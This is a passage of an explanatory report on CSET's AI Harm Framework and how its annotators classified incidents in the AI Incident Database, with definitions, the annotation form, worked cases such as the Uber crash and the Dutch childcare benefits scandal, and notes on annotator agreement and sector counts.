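# CSET's AI Harm Framework and Its Use on the AI Incident Database

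## What is the CSET framework, and why was it built?

The CSET AI Harm Framework is a scheme for deciding whether an event counts as harm from artificial intelligence and for describing that harm consistently. Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase introduced it in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a July 2023 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They wrote the report for researchers and organisations that track cases in which AI has hurt or nearly hurt someone.

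Much of the report defines AI harm. Hoffmann and Frase say an AI harm must have four elements: someone or something affected, a harm or a reasonable chance of one, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. They separate tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify (a broken arm, lost income), from intangible harm such as discrimination, which an outsider usually cannot observe directly. They also distinguish harm that happened from harm that could have happened. The rest of the report explains how other organisations can adapt this structure and works through one example, the version CSET built to classify cases in the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Hoffmann and Frase left the severity of a harm and how widely it spreads to a future version.

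### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an archive of reported harms and near harms involving AI. It opened to the public in November 2020 under the Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil society groups. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, now runs it.

In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), Sean McGregor, one of the creators of the AI Incident Database (AIID), explained why it was built. The aviation industry has long shared records of accidents and close calls, a practice McGregor partly credited for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. AI developers had no shared record, so companies kept making the same mistakes. He also modeled the database on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly disclosed software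 security flaw a number that anyone can cite. The AIID numbers its incidents in the same way so that outsiders can attach their own analysis to a specific incident.

Anyone can submit a document, usually a news article, for an editor to review. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets out the current rules, distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is one source document, while an incident is a numbered entry for one event and may include many reports. The entry for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes already had 18 in 2020. The editor checks that the document describes a specific event, that the event did harm or nearly did, and that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editor then adds the document to the event's existing entry or, if there isn't one, opens a new entry. Editors record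 what the sources publicly allege without ruling on whether it is true, and they are supposed to make that clear in the wording of the entry.

By June 2023, the AIID held more than 2,500 reports on more than 540 incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They also found that, although anyone may submit material, 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

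### Why the counts did not match

In 2023, both the AIID and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) collected AI incidents. Hoffmann and Frase noted that both showed a steep rise in harms but that their totals were far apart. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that on 5 May 2024 AIAAIC listed 905 incidents and the AIID listed 657.

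Differences in scope probably explain some of the gap. AIAAIC accepts controversies as well as incidents. Its 2024 entries included ones about Adobe training its Firefly image generator on competitors' images and OpenAI scraping YouTube to train GPT-4. Agarwal and Nene point out that whether either counts as an AI incident depends on whose definition is used.

A researcher could not simply merge the two lists because they recorded different things. Agarwal and Nene found only six data fields in common: an identifier, a title, a description, a date, and the system's developer and deployer. AIAAIC had no equivalent to the AIID's field for harmed parties, and the AIID's basic entries lacked AIAAIC's fields for country and sector. A researcher therefore could not readily use both lists to find out which groups AI harms in which countries.

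The mismatch is larger still with the incident monitor that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, was preparing when the CSET report came out. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents there in 2026, more than six times the AIID's total, along with 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly lead to an incident. Definitions account for only part of the gap. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the others can be counted as a second incident. An AIID editor would normally attach it to the existing entry. Hoffmann and Frase named both definitions and collection methods as causes of the divergence. Any framework can improve comparability only so far, because a common definition of harm doesn't prevent double counting.

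CSET worried that two teams working from different databases might make different recommendations, and that nobody would be able to tell whether the cases or the definitions caused the difference. It did not expect everyone to agree on what harm is, since the answer depends on local law and custom. Views of what counts as harm from libel, for instance, vary so much that people look for the most favorable country in which to sue.

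The available data on AI incidents was also poor. In *AI Incident Collection*, a later CSET explainer, Frase and Dixon describe AI incident reporting as mostly "citizen" reporting, which journalists, academics and other watchdogs do voluntarily. They write that the data is often messy, incomplete and slow to analyse. Structuring it has a drawback too, which they illustrate with bank reporting in the United States. Banks must file a highly structured form for any transaction over $10,000. The form is easy to analyse, but criminals found ways to move money without triggering it. A later form, with room for free text, is harder to analyse but much better at catching new schemes. Hoffmann and Frase faced a similar choice with AI harm. They wanted enough detail to capture how incidents differ, and categories broad enough to group similar ones. They judged every element of the framework against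 both aims.

### The framework and the taxonomy

Their solution was to fix the structure and leave the key definitions open. The framework is that general structure, and it belongs to no particular database. The taxonomy is CSET's own version of it for the AIID, with the definitions filled in. (Hoffmann and Frase sometimes use "taxonomy" for any filled-in version, which can confuse a first-time reader.)

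Most importantly, the framework leaves the definition of "AI" open. It does so because governments often define the term vaguely on purpose, to avoid accidentally exempting some technology from regulation, while academic definitions tend to rely on technical details that public incident reports often omit. For its taxonomy, CSET chose a definition that covers machine learning and other contemporary techniques but excludes traditional automation and rule-based or statistical formulas. An organisation interested in all kinds of algorithms could include those. Organisations can also adapt the harm categories. In the report's example, a vehicle maintenance depot that uses AI to schedule repairs might add lost time as a tangible harm.

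Hoffmann and Frase describe the adaptation as a procedure of six steps:

1. **Choose the data and the goals.** The organisation studies what its dataset contains and where it is weak, then decides what it wants to learn. CSET wanted details of actual and potential harms, in order to identify, track and reduce the risks.
2. **Define the elements.** It settles what can be harmed, what counts as harm or potential harm, what a direct link is and what AI is, along with each category of harm and any extra facts worth recording. The authors advise borrowing widely accepted definitions where they exist.
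3. **Modify the structure.** It adds, merges or drops categories to suit. CSET added a "near miss" level for tangible harm. For intangible harm it gave up separating the actual from the potential, partly because AIID reports often held too little detail to tell.
4. **Document the choices.** It writes down the goals, definitions and changes, with examples that include borderline cases.
5. **Test the result.** It classifies a representative set of incidents, looks at what went wrong and refines the definitions.
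6. **Repeat.**

An organisation that builds its own dataset will discover the data's limits only gradually, so the authors suggest going through the steps quickly and often.

Comparing results across organisations depends mostly on documentation. Two organisations can follow the procedure faithfully and still reach different totals, because they are free to define AI or harm differently. Their documentation lets an analyst trace the disagreement. If one counts rule-based software and the other doesn't, for example, the analyst can set those cases aside before combining the rest. This works only if other organisations use the same basic structure and publish their choices. CSET has put its annotation guide online.

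### From the first edition to the end of annotation

CSET's involvement with the AIID predates the framework. Its researcher Zachary Arnold contributed to the database's original criteria for what counts as an incident, as McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) acknowledge in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. From the start, the database also left analysis to others and allowed rival taxonomies, because members of its first host, the Partnership on AI, disagreed too much to endorse a single view. McGregor recalls that in 2018 a working group discussed backing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, but dropped the idea because members could not agree on whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people.

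CSET supplied the first taxonomy. McGregor (2021) announced it on 8 July 2021 in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, crediting Arnold and Helen Toner of CSET, among others, along with a changing group of Georgetown students who filled in the entries. This first edition, labeled CSETv0 in the database, covers 100 incidents.

The 2023 framework came from a separate round of work. Over about a year, CSET's annotators, who read an incident's reports and fill in the fields, worked through roughly 100 AIID incidents. The team revised its definitions as awkward cases turned up, and based the framework on what it learned. CSET also talked with the Responsible AI Collaborative, the OECD, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the research organisation MITRE and the auditing firm ORCAA about how to describe and track AI harm, and it matched their terminology where it could. The resulting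 taxonomy is the second edition of CSET's scheme, and the database labels it CSETv1.

According to CSET's project repository, the team developed and applied the taxonomy between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped annotating incidents. The report appeared about halfway through that period, which is partly why the published totals vary. In a September 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hoffmann and Frase put the number of classified incidents at around 70, fewer than the 100 or so on which the framework was based. Perhaps some early annotations still needed redoing under the final definitions, though Hoffmann and Frase do not say.

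A year later, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), including Frase, counted 214 incidents classified under the taxonomy, out of more than 750 in the AIID, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. Hoffmann (2025) writes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that CSET annotated and classified "more than 200" incidents, almost certainly rounding the same figure.

The repository's own total of "nearly 300" incidents is harder to reconcile with these figures. Annotation had stopped before Paeth and colleagues published their count, so later work probably doesn't explain the difference. The checking process is a more likely explanation. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, two annotators classified every incident independently, and peer review and random quality checks followed before publication. The database also keeps at least some annotators'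 work as separate sets, one of them named *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. The repository's total may therefore include incidents that annotators had started but that never cleared review for publication. No source confirms this, and the gap of about 80 incidents may have a more ordinary cause.

The figure of 214 is safer for anyone using the data, because it counts classifications that were in the database. Those classifications covered fewer than three in ten of the incidents the database then held, and Hoffmann notes that CSET did not select its incidents at random. The figure counts incidents examined, including some that did not meet CSET's definition of AI harm.

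## How does the scheme decide whether an incident is an AI harm?

CSET counts an incident as an AI harm only if it has all four elements of the definition: an affected entity, a harm event or harm issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Severity does not make up for a missing element. A fatal accident caused by ordinary software does not qualify, and neither does a crash of an AI-driven vehicle if the AI played no part in it.

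Most of the difficulty lies in the definitions that Hoffmann and Frase chose for the taxonomy.

### What counts as harm, and to whom

Tangible harm in the taxonomy means physical injury (including death), financial loss or physical damage. The threshold is low enough that scraped skin counts as an injury. A shortened life also counts. Financial loss means being unable to keep, have or get something monetary, so it includes payments wrongly withheld as well as money taken away. Physical damage can affect objects, infrastructure or the natural environment, and infrastructure counts as damaged even if it only works less well than before.

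Annotators also give tangible harm a level. Hoffmann and Frase explain the levels with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss, because only luck or unusual intervention prevented the injury. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because nobody was in immediate danger but the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later. Strictly, a near miss is a kind of harm issue, but annotators record it as a separate level. The level is a poor guide to how dangerous the fault is, because the car makes the same mistake in all three cases and the level depends on who happened to be there.

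A harm issue doesn't require an accident. Hoffmann and Frase include "snow-blindness", the tendency of self-driving systems to lose track of lanes and obstacles in bad weather, because partly automated cars already drive in snow. By contrast, CSET's *Understanding AI Harms*, a plain-language guide to the framework, classes an American AI system accidentally launching nuclear weapons as a speculative harm, since the United States has no such system and nobody is currently exposed to one. That scenario would fail the four-part test for the same reasons.

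The levels apply only to tangible harm, because the line between actual and potential is much harder to draw for intangible harm. Annotators record three kinds of intangible harm, which Hoffmann and Frase call "special interest" harms:

- detrimental content, such as misinformation, hate speech, deepfakes, threats, scam emails and the promotion of self-harm;
- differential treatment of a person or group on the basis of a protected characteristic;
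- harm to human rights, civil rights, civil liberties or democratic norms.

Hoffmann and Frase chose these three because they come up fairly often in the AIID, interest policymakers, and are easier to judge than most intangible harms. Psychological harm and privacy violations have no category of their own. Discrimination can also violate civil rights, but CSET gave it its own category to study it separately.

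The instructions to annotators set a different standard of proof for each kind. For differential treatment, annotators may answer "yes" only on clear evidence, and never just because they would expect a system of that type to discriminate. The protected characteristics include geography, ideology and financial means as well as race, sex, religion and disability. For detrimental content, annotators need only find that such content was involved. According to the instructions, this content can lead to injury, damage or loss but is often harmless in itself. A "yes" for detrimental content is therefore weaker evidence that anyone suffered than a "yes" for differential treatment.

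The harmed entity can be a person, a group, a company, a place, a product or the natural environment. For tangible harm, the entity must be specific and "potentially identifiable", meaning that identifying information exists and someone could in principle find it. Hospital patients whom a faulty AI tool misdiagnosed with cancer would meet this requirement even if no news report named them.

An entity that suffers intangible harm need only be "characterizable". This lower threshold suits harms that tend to fall on groups. Hoffmann and Frase cite Google's AdSense, which placed advertisements for criminal-record checks more often on searches for Black-identifying names than white-identifying ones. An annotator can describe the harmed group by race without identifying any of its members. An annotator can also describe a group by a shared experience, as in the instructions' examples of "visitors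 to the park" and "Twitter users".

### What counts as AI, and as a direct link

To count as AI under the taxonomy, a machine must be able to learn and to carry out tasks that usually take human intelligence, such as reasoning or writing coherent text. The definition excludes rule-based, statistical and theory-derived algorithms, so a formula that a person wrote does not count, even if it makes the same decisions as a trained model would.

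The AI system's behaviour must also be directly linked to the harm. The system need not be the only cause, and it need not have malfunctioned. The harm can come from misuse, as when someone makes deepfake pornography, or from a system that worked exactly as its makers intended. But the mere presence of an AI system is not enough. In one example from CSET's guide, a child dials a random number on a phone that contains an AI assistant and runs up a large bill, which has no direct link to the assistant's behaviour. The guide contrasts this with an AI recruitment tool that uses names to recommend applicants and is directly linked to the discriminatory results.

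Hoffmann and Frase's standard is that the harm *would not* have occurred if the system had not been involved or had behaved differently. The annotators' form has a weaker version, in which "yes" means that the harm *may not* have occurred if the technology had acted differently.

The one-word difference between the form and the report's definition changes which cases pass. Suppose a bank's AI gives a loan applicant a low score, and the loan officer might well have refused the applicant anyway. The case passes on the form because a better score might have changed the outcome, but it fails on the report's definition because nobody can say that it would have. The form's wording may be looser because news stories seldom establish what would have happened otherwise. Still, anyone using the data should read a "yes" on this question as a plausible causal role, and not assume the annotator established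 that the outcome would have been different.

### How annotators fill in the form

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists the fields of the form, which begins with eight questions about the setting. Four cover whether the system could act on physical objects, whether it was for entertainment, whether the incident was about a study of data rather than an AI, and whether someone had deployed or sold the system. The other four cover whether the incident was a test or demonstration, distinguishing tests by developers from tests by users, and controlled conditions from operational ones.

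These questions help the annotator judge whether harm was likely in that setting. As the AI Incident Database explains, incidents with physical objects more often involve damage or injury, while a developer's test under controlled conditions is less likely to expose anyone to harm. A user's test is riskier, because the user may not know the system as well. None of this settles the matter, since software with no physical presence can still do harm. (The form's instructions also contain what looks like a copying error. For the question about developers' tests in operational conditions, they tell annotators to answer "yes" if the test took place in controlled ones.)

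The annotator then applies the four-part test twice, first for tangible harm and then for intangible harm.

| Step | Tangible track | Intangible track |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Did loss, damage or injury occur, or could it have? | Was there a special-interest harm, or a risk of one? |
| AI | Does the incident involve an AI system? | Same question |
| Link | Does a clear, direct link connect the technology to the outcome? | Same question |
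| Entity | Is there a potentially identifiable, specific entity? | Is there a characterizable class or subgroup? |
| Result | The level of AI tangible harm | Whether an AI special-interest intangible harm occurred |

Before the first step of the intangible track, the annotator answers five narrower questions: whether the incident affected access to critical or public services, whether it violated rights or democratic norms, whether it disproportionately affected or targeted a minor, whether it involved detrimental content, and whether anyone was treated differently because of a protected characteristic. Minors have their own question because US federal law protects people from age discrimination only if they are over 40.

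The two results are independent, so an incident can be an AI harm on one track, both or neither. The steps within each track are also largely separate. The annotator decides whether harm occurred while ignoring whether AI was involved and whether anyone can identify the victim. A "yes" at the first step therefore means only that there was harm of some kind. The last row combines the answers, and it is the row a researcher needs to count AI harms.

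Many questions also allow "maybe". Annotators use it when a report doesn't make clear how someone used the system, when the causal link is uncertain, or when they cannot tell AI from ordinary automation or a rule-based expert system. If they leave the final result blank or mark it "unclear", they must briefly explain why. These options let annotators avoid recording missing information as a "no", but anyone counting the incidents must decide how to treat the uncertain ones.

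Even with two independent annotators, peer review and spot checks, the AIID warns that mistakes happen and invites readers to report them.

The remaining fields describe the incident without affecting the verdict. They include the date and place, the sector, any critical infrastructure affected, the system's inputs and methods, and whether someone designed it to do harm. Annotators count deaths and injuries, but a lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury, as the taxonomy does not yet measure severity. They also assign one of three levels of autonomy, numbered from the most autonomous to the least:

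1. The system operates with no human oversight at the time.
2. The system acts by itself, but a human watches and can override it in real time.
3. The system gives information or a suggestion to a human, who decides whether to act on it.

### Three short cases

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The harm and the victim are not in dispute, so whether this is an AI harm depends on the link between the AI system and her death. According to the crash investigation, as reported by Fortune (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact. But the system first classified her as a vehicle, changed its classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The investigation also found that the system's design did not account for jaywalkers. Hoffmann and Frase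 therefore count her death as an AI harm.

The car's human safety driver was streaming a television show until about the time of the crash, according to police reports collected on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* page. An attentive driver might have saved Herzberg, but the link test doesn't require the AI to be the only cause. For the autonomy field, an annotator could defend level 2, because Uber had put a human in the car to watch and intervene, or level 1, because she apparently wasn't watching. The incident page gives "no" for special-interest intangible harm and shows no autonomy level or tangible harm level.

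The Delhi metro crash of December 2017 was not an AI harm because the AI's behaviour played no part in it. An empty driverless train broke through a depot wall during trials. Hoffmann and Frase accept that the train was AI-powered, but staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 31* page still attributes the accident to "faulty brakes", although Delhi Metro blamed human error and suspended four officials. A mechanical brake failure would not make the crash an AI harm either, since the AI would not have caused it. Annotators using the first edition of CSET's scheme called the crash a near miss, but the second edition's definitions count a broken wall as physical damage, so the crash did cause tangible harm.

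For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that included a multiplier for race. A 2019 study in the Mass General Brigham health system showed that the formula underestimated the risk to African-American patients, and Hoffmann and Frase think it probably affected the care of tens of thousands of Black Americans. They accept that the formula is directly linked to the harm, but they don't count this as an AI harm because the formula is not an AI system.

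The published annotation on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 79* page likewise states, "There is no AI." The page still lists "yes" under special-interest intangible harm because that field covers only the first step of the track. A researcher who counted every "yes" in that field would wrongly count the kidney formula as an AI harm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Hoffmann and Frase use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as their example of one incident with both tangible and intangible harm. Journalists revealed in 2018 that the Dutch Tax Authority was using software to predict who might be committing benefit fraud. The system treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, and it had wrongly accused thousands of families. The authority stopped their payments and pushed many into debt. The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021.

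The AIID's public pages show only a few of the annotators' answers, so readers must infer the rest from the form's definitions. The opening questions are easy to answer. The system predicted fraud, could not move physical objects, and had nothing to do with entertainment. The authority was using it on real families rather than testing it. People could lose money because of its output, so harm could reasonably be expected.

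On the tangible track, the harm is financial loss, which covers both the benefits families stopped receiving and the money they had to pay back. Because these losses happened, the incident's level is "harm event", provided the other elements are present.

Whether the system was AI depends on how it worked. The Politico journalist Heikkila reported in *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms* (2022) that the authorities used a "self-learning algorithm" to create risk profiles. The annotators apparently relied on descriptions like this. Their note, which appears in English on the AI Incident Database's Japanese page for the incident, *インシデント 101*, records "financial harm and intangible harm" and adds that the model was "described as a self-learning black box algorithm". If officials had instead written a fixed checklist that gave extra points for a second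 nationality, the case would have failed for the same reason as the kidney formula, even though the families would have been no better off.

The direct link is the hardest element to establish. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) blames much of the scandal on people and rules: rigid interpretations of the law, ruthless recovery of benefits, and officials who failed to act on warnings. Parents could be accused of fraud over a missing signature. Even with a fair algorithm, some of them would probably have suffered under those rules. The link is easy to accept under the form's wording, because many families might have escaped if the system had not flagged them. The report's stricter wording covers any family that came under suspicion only because of its risk score. It seems very likely that such families existed, which is enough to make the incident an AI harm but not to blame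 the algorithm for every loss in the scandal. One news report in the AIID's entry puts the number of wrongly accused families at 26,000, and the annotation does not divide them by cause.

The entity element is simpler because the families are specific and the authority's own records would identify them. Some have also spoken publicly, including Chermaine Leysner, whom Heikkila interviewed. Since all four elements are present, the tangible result is a harm event.

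On the intangible track, the incident clearly affected access to a public service but involved no detrimental content. The question about minors is debatable, since children suffered when their parents lost money but the system did not target them. Differential treatment is the clearest "yes", and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* page lists its basis as "nation of origin, citizenship, immigrant status". The causal link is stronger here than on the tangible track because the model itself used nationality as a risk factor, whereas harsh recovery rules could ruin a family of any background. Families with a second nationality also form a characterizable group, so they need not be identified individually. The result is an AI special-interest intangible harm, with no level attached.

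The published annotation lists the sector as public administration. The autonomy level was probably 3, if officials chose whether to act on the risk scores, though Heikkila's account suggests that they penalised families on the basis of little more than those scores. The form has number fields for deaths and injuries but none for money, so how much the families owed could appear only in an annotator's notes.

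## What did classifying real incidents show about defining AI harm?

Hoffmann and Frase report that CSET's annotators mostly agreed about tangible harm, identifying death most consistently, but disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened. They attribute this to differences in background and values. They give no figures, so the claim rests on the team's own account of its work.

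The first edition's results point the same way. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, annotators gave a definite answer on deaths for all 100 incidents, marking 8 as fatal and 92 as not fatal. But when asked whether an incident had caused harm or only nearly done so, they chose "unclear" for 44. The comparison makes the question about deaths look slightly easier to answer than it was, because its instructions told annotators to answer "false" whenever they found no evidence that anyone had died.

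Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the difficulty with a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. A bystander can see the video and the child's tears, but not the harm itself, which could occur even if the child didn't cry. The harm is also hard to verify afterwards, unlike a broken arm, which a doctor can still find.

### The bald referee

In October 2020 the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a match against Ayr United using a camera with AI ball-tracking. The camera kept following an official's bald head instead of the ball, so viewers missed much of the play. Hoffmann and Frase use the case to show how reasonable people can disagree about whether harm occurred. Some would call it a disappointment, while others would argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

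CSET's two editions recorded *Incident 80* differently. An older copy of the incident's AI Incident Database page shows that the first edition's annotators chose "psychological harm" and "harm caused". The current page shows that the second edition's answer on special-interest intangible harm was "no", but it still lists livestream viewers as the harmed party.

The second edition has no category for psychological harm, so two annotators can both answer "no" even if they disagree about whether the fans were distressed. Dropping the category is reasonable for anyone who wants consistent data, but it leaves out a lot of harm. Psychological harm was the second most common type in the first edition, with 18 incidents, one more than physical harm. CSET favoured harms that were frequent and easy to judge, so it probably left out psychological harm because it is hard to judge.

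### Harm that may or may not have happened

Hoffmann and Frase separated harm events from harm issues because the two have different practical uses. Developers can learn from issues what to fix before anyone gets hurt. Events show whether existing safeguards work and sometimes reveal harms that nobody expected. CSET kept the distinction for tangible harm but dropped it for intangible harm after reviewing many incidents.

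More thorough journalism could supply details that news reports lack, but the line between actual and potential intangible harm would still be unclear. Paeth and colleagues agree that it is hard to know whether an intangible harm definitely happened or only had some chance of happening.

Annotators can know every fact of a case and still disagree about when harm began, because they have different ideas of what counts as harm. For example, researchers found that they could extract training images, including pictures of real people, from AI image generators. Hoffmann and Frase call this a potential violation of privacy and data protection rights. One annotator might say that the privacy violation began when a developer trained a model on the pictures, another when someone extracted them, and a third only when someone misused them.

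Because the two levels are merged, a "yes" for special-interest intangible harm can mean either that someone suffered discrimination or that there was a risk of it. The form is also inconsistent. In the version reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the question covers a harm "or risk of harm", but the definition underneath covers only harm that occurred, so an annotator who followed the definition literally would leave out the risks. The number of "yes" answers is therefore a poor guide to how often these harms happened.

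### Harm to groups

The AdSense case shows why CSET loosened the entity test for intangible harm. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, searched Google for her name and found an ad headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" She then compared searches for different names. Press accounts on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 19* page report that Black-identifying names, such as Lakisha and Darnell, were 25% more likely to bring up ads for criminal-record checks. The ads appeared whether or not the company behind them had a criminal record for that name.

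Sweeney is easy to identify, but her one search could not prove discrimination because people with white-identifying names sometimes got the same advertisements. She could show it only by comparing how often the advertisements appeared across many names. An annotator can therefore identify the group that Google's system treated worse, but not any individual who would have avoided the advertisement with a different name.

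Under the stricter entity test for tangible harm, the AdSense case could easily fail.

The same database entry includes a 2015 study from Carnegie Mellon University, which found that Google showed women fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs. The researchers simulated job seekers with an automated tool, AdFisher, so there were no real victims to identify, but women were clearly the disadvantaged group.

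The looser test probably excludes very few incidents, because almost any intangible harm affects some group that an annotator can describe.

### What the second edition changed

Annotators using the first edition had to make several broad judgments about each incident. The second edition broke some of these into smaller questions and dropped others.

| First edition's question | Answers for 100 incidents | Second edition | Stated reason |
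|---|---|---|---|
| Was there harm or a near miss? | 41 harm, 15 near miss, 44 unclear | Separate questions on harm, AI, link and entity | More consistent data |
| How severe was it? | 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe, 16 unclear | Dropped for now | Measures still under research |
| Was it deliberate? | 72 accident, 4 deliberate or expected, 24 unclear | Did someone design or deploy the AI to do this harm? | None given |
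| What kind of AI failure was it? | 45 specification, 35 robustness, 16 assurance, 22 unclear; some incidents had several | Dropped | None given |

Thin news reports may explain many of the 44 "unclear" answers on harm, but the question was also a problem. The published results contain only three answers: harm, near miss and unclear. None fits the earlier example of a self-driving car running a red light at an empty junction, which the second edition would call a harm issue. The question also combined tangible and intangible harm. CSET has not published a breakdown of the 44, so it is impossible to say how many came from missing facts and how many from the question's design.

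The second edition's smaller questions, with their "maybe" options, show where an annotator's doubt lies, though they don't supply the missing facts.

The severity scale also had problems. "Moderate" could mean that someone was injured or nearly injured, or that political interests were materially affected. "Severe" included cases in which a small number of people died. Yet annotators recorded deaths in eight incidents and rated only six as severe, and the published counts imply that at most one was rated "critical", the top category. At least one fatal incident must therefore have been rated lower or marked "unclear". Perhaps the annotators doubted that the AI was to blame. Hoffmann and Frase don't mention these problems when they leave severity to later work.

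The first edition of the framework classified an incident as "deliberate or expected" if the system behaved roughly as someone responsible for it expected. A biased benefits system that worked as planned could fall under that label even if nobody wanted to hurt the families. The second edition's criteria are whether someone built or deployed the system to do harm and, if so, whether the reported harm was the one they intended. This separates intended harm from harm caused by a system working as expected, which may be why CSET made the change. Intent is still no easier to discover. Hoffmann writes in her 2025 report that judging borderline cases would require knowledge of developers' decisions that outsiders generally lack.

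We can also only infer why the question about AI failure was dropped. The first edition offered three types: specification failure, where the system's behaviour did not match its designer's true intentions; robustness failure, where its surroundings or inputs made it unsafe; and assurance failure, where people could not adequately monitor or control it. Hoffmann and Frase note that developers rarely publish technical details, and the first edition's annotators marked the cause of the AdSense case "unknown/unclear". The failure types also fit deepfake pornography poorly, because the AI may work perfectly.

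CSET may also have been content to leave causes to others. The AIID hosts Goals, Methods, and Failures, a scheme whose annotators look for technical causes and mark each as known or potential. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates schemes like this one, which classify why an incident occurred, from schemes like CSET's, which classify what harm it caused. The first edition of CSET's framework had tried to classify both causes and harm.

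### How far the annotators agreed

According to Paeth and colleagues, one of the taxonomy's main aims was to reduce variation between annotators. The questions about the setting, such as whether the system was for entertainment, helped by focusing annotators on the essential details. Some variation remained, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. Paeth and colleagues conclude that better definitions, examples and procedures can reduce disagreement but not remove it. Frase co-wrote the paper, so this is partly CSET's own assessment of its taxonomy.

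The questions about the setting might also make annotators agree for the wrong reason. For example, the form's guidance suggests that detrimental content is less likely in entertainment because people expect less truth from it. Two annotators who read this may both overlook the same harmful video. Greater agreement makes the data more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

CSET does not appear to have published how often its annotators agreed, which is surprising because two people independently classified every incident. Neither Hoffmann and Frase nor Paeth and colleagues give a figure, and the AIID describes the checking process without reporting its results. If the separate annotation sets in the database preserve the annotators' original answers, an outside researcher could still calculate the agreement rate.

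Two other projects show what such a figure might look like, though neither used CSET's taxonomy. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 child-related AI incidents and checked agreement on a random sample of 150, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. Agreement was acceptable on categories of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed, where it fell below the conventional threshold of 0.80. The researchers therefore treated any finding that relied on the failure codes as provisional. If CSET's annotators had similar trouble, dropping the question about AI failure was sensible.

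*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which presents a taxonomy for AI security incidents, found that annotators disagreed most on the harm fields. Three people tagged five incidents, and the average overlap between their tags was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the three had much less background than the third, which the paper takes as a sign that annotators need guidelines. Five incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, but the two projects disagree about whether harm is the easy or the hard part of classifying an incident, so CSET's agreement rate is difficult to estimate from this result.

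### How many incidents meet the definition

The AI Incident Database charts the incidents that CSET classified, first all of them and then only those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. The largest sectors fare very differently:

| Sector | All classified incidents | Meet the definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 72% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 54% |
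| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 | 75% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Education | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Public administration | 13 | 9 | 69% |

The definition can change which sector looks worse. Entertainment has more incidents than transport overall, but transport has more that count as AI harm.

The definition covers harm issues as well as harm events, so an incident can meet it without anyone having been hurt. The AIID doesn't explain how its filter treats "maybe" answers, or whether an incident can qualify on the intangible track alone. The figures on unequal treatment suggest that it can, since 37 of 43 incidents involving race meet the definition, as do 18 of 21 involving sex and all 11 involving religion. So many probably wouldn't qualify if the filter required tangible harm, though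 some may also have involved financial loss or injury.

These shares are higher than for most sectors, probably because clear evidence of unequal treatment already establishes a harm and a group that suffered it. The incident can then fail the test only if the system involved is not AI or is not directly linked to the harm. The kidney formula is not AI, so it is presumably one of the six race cases that failed.

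The sector and treatment charts don't show which part of the test an incident failed. The football camera is probably among the 16 entertainment cases that dropped out because they involved no harm that the taxonomy recognises. Some education cases may have failed because the software wasn't AI. In their introduction, Hoffmann and Frase cite a flawed algorithm for grading Irish school-leavers as an example of harm involving AI, yet a purely statistical grading formula would fail their taxonomy's test. The charts therefore can't show whether AI in schools is relatively harmless or whether much of the software involved is too simple to count as AI.

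The categories also overlap, since annotators could choose several sectors or several grounds of unequal treatment for one incident. The sector counts add up to 268, more than the 214 classified incidents that Paeth and colleagues counted, so adding up the bars will not give the number of AI harms. Most of the categories are small, so reclassifying just two education incidents could raise that sector's share from 40% to 53%.

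## What does the scheme miss, and what has been done about it?

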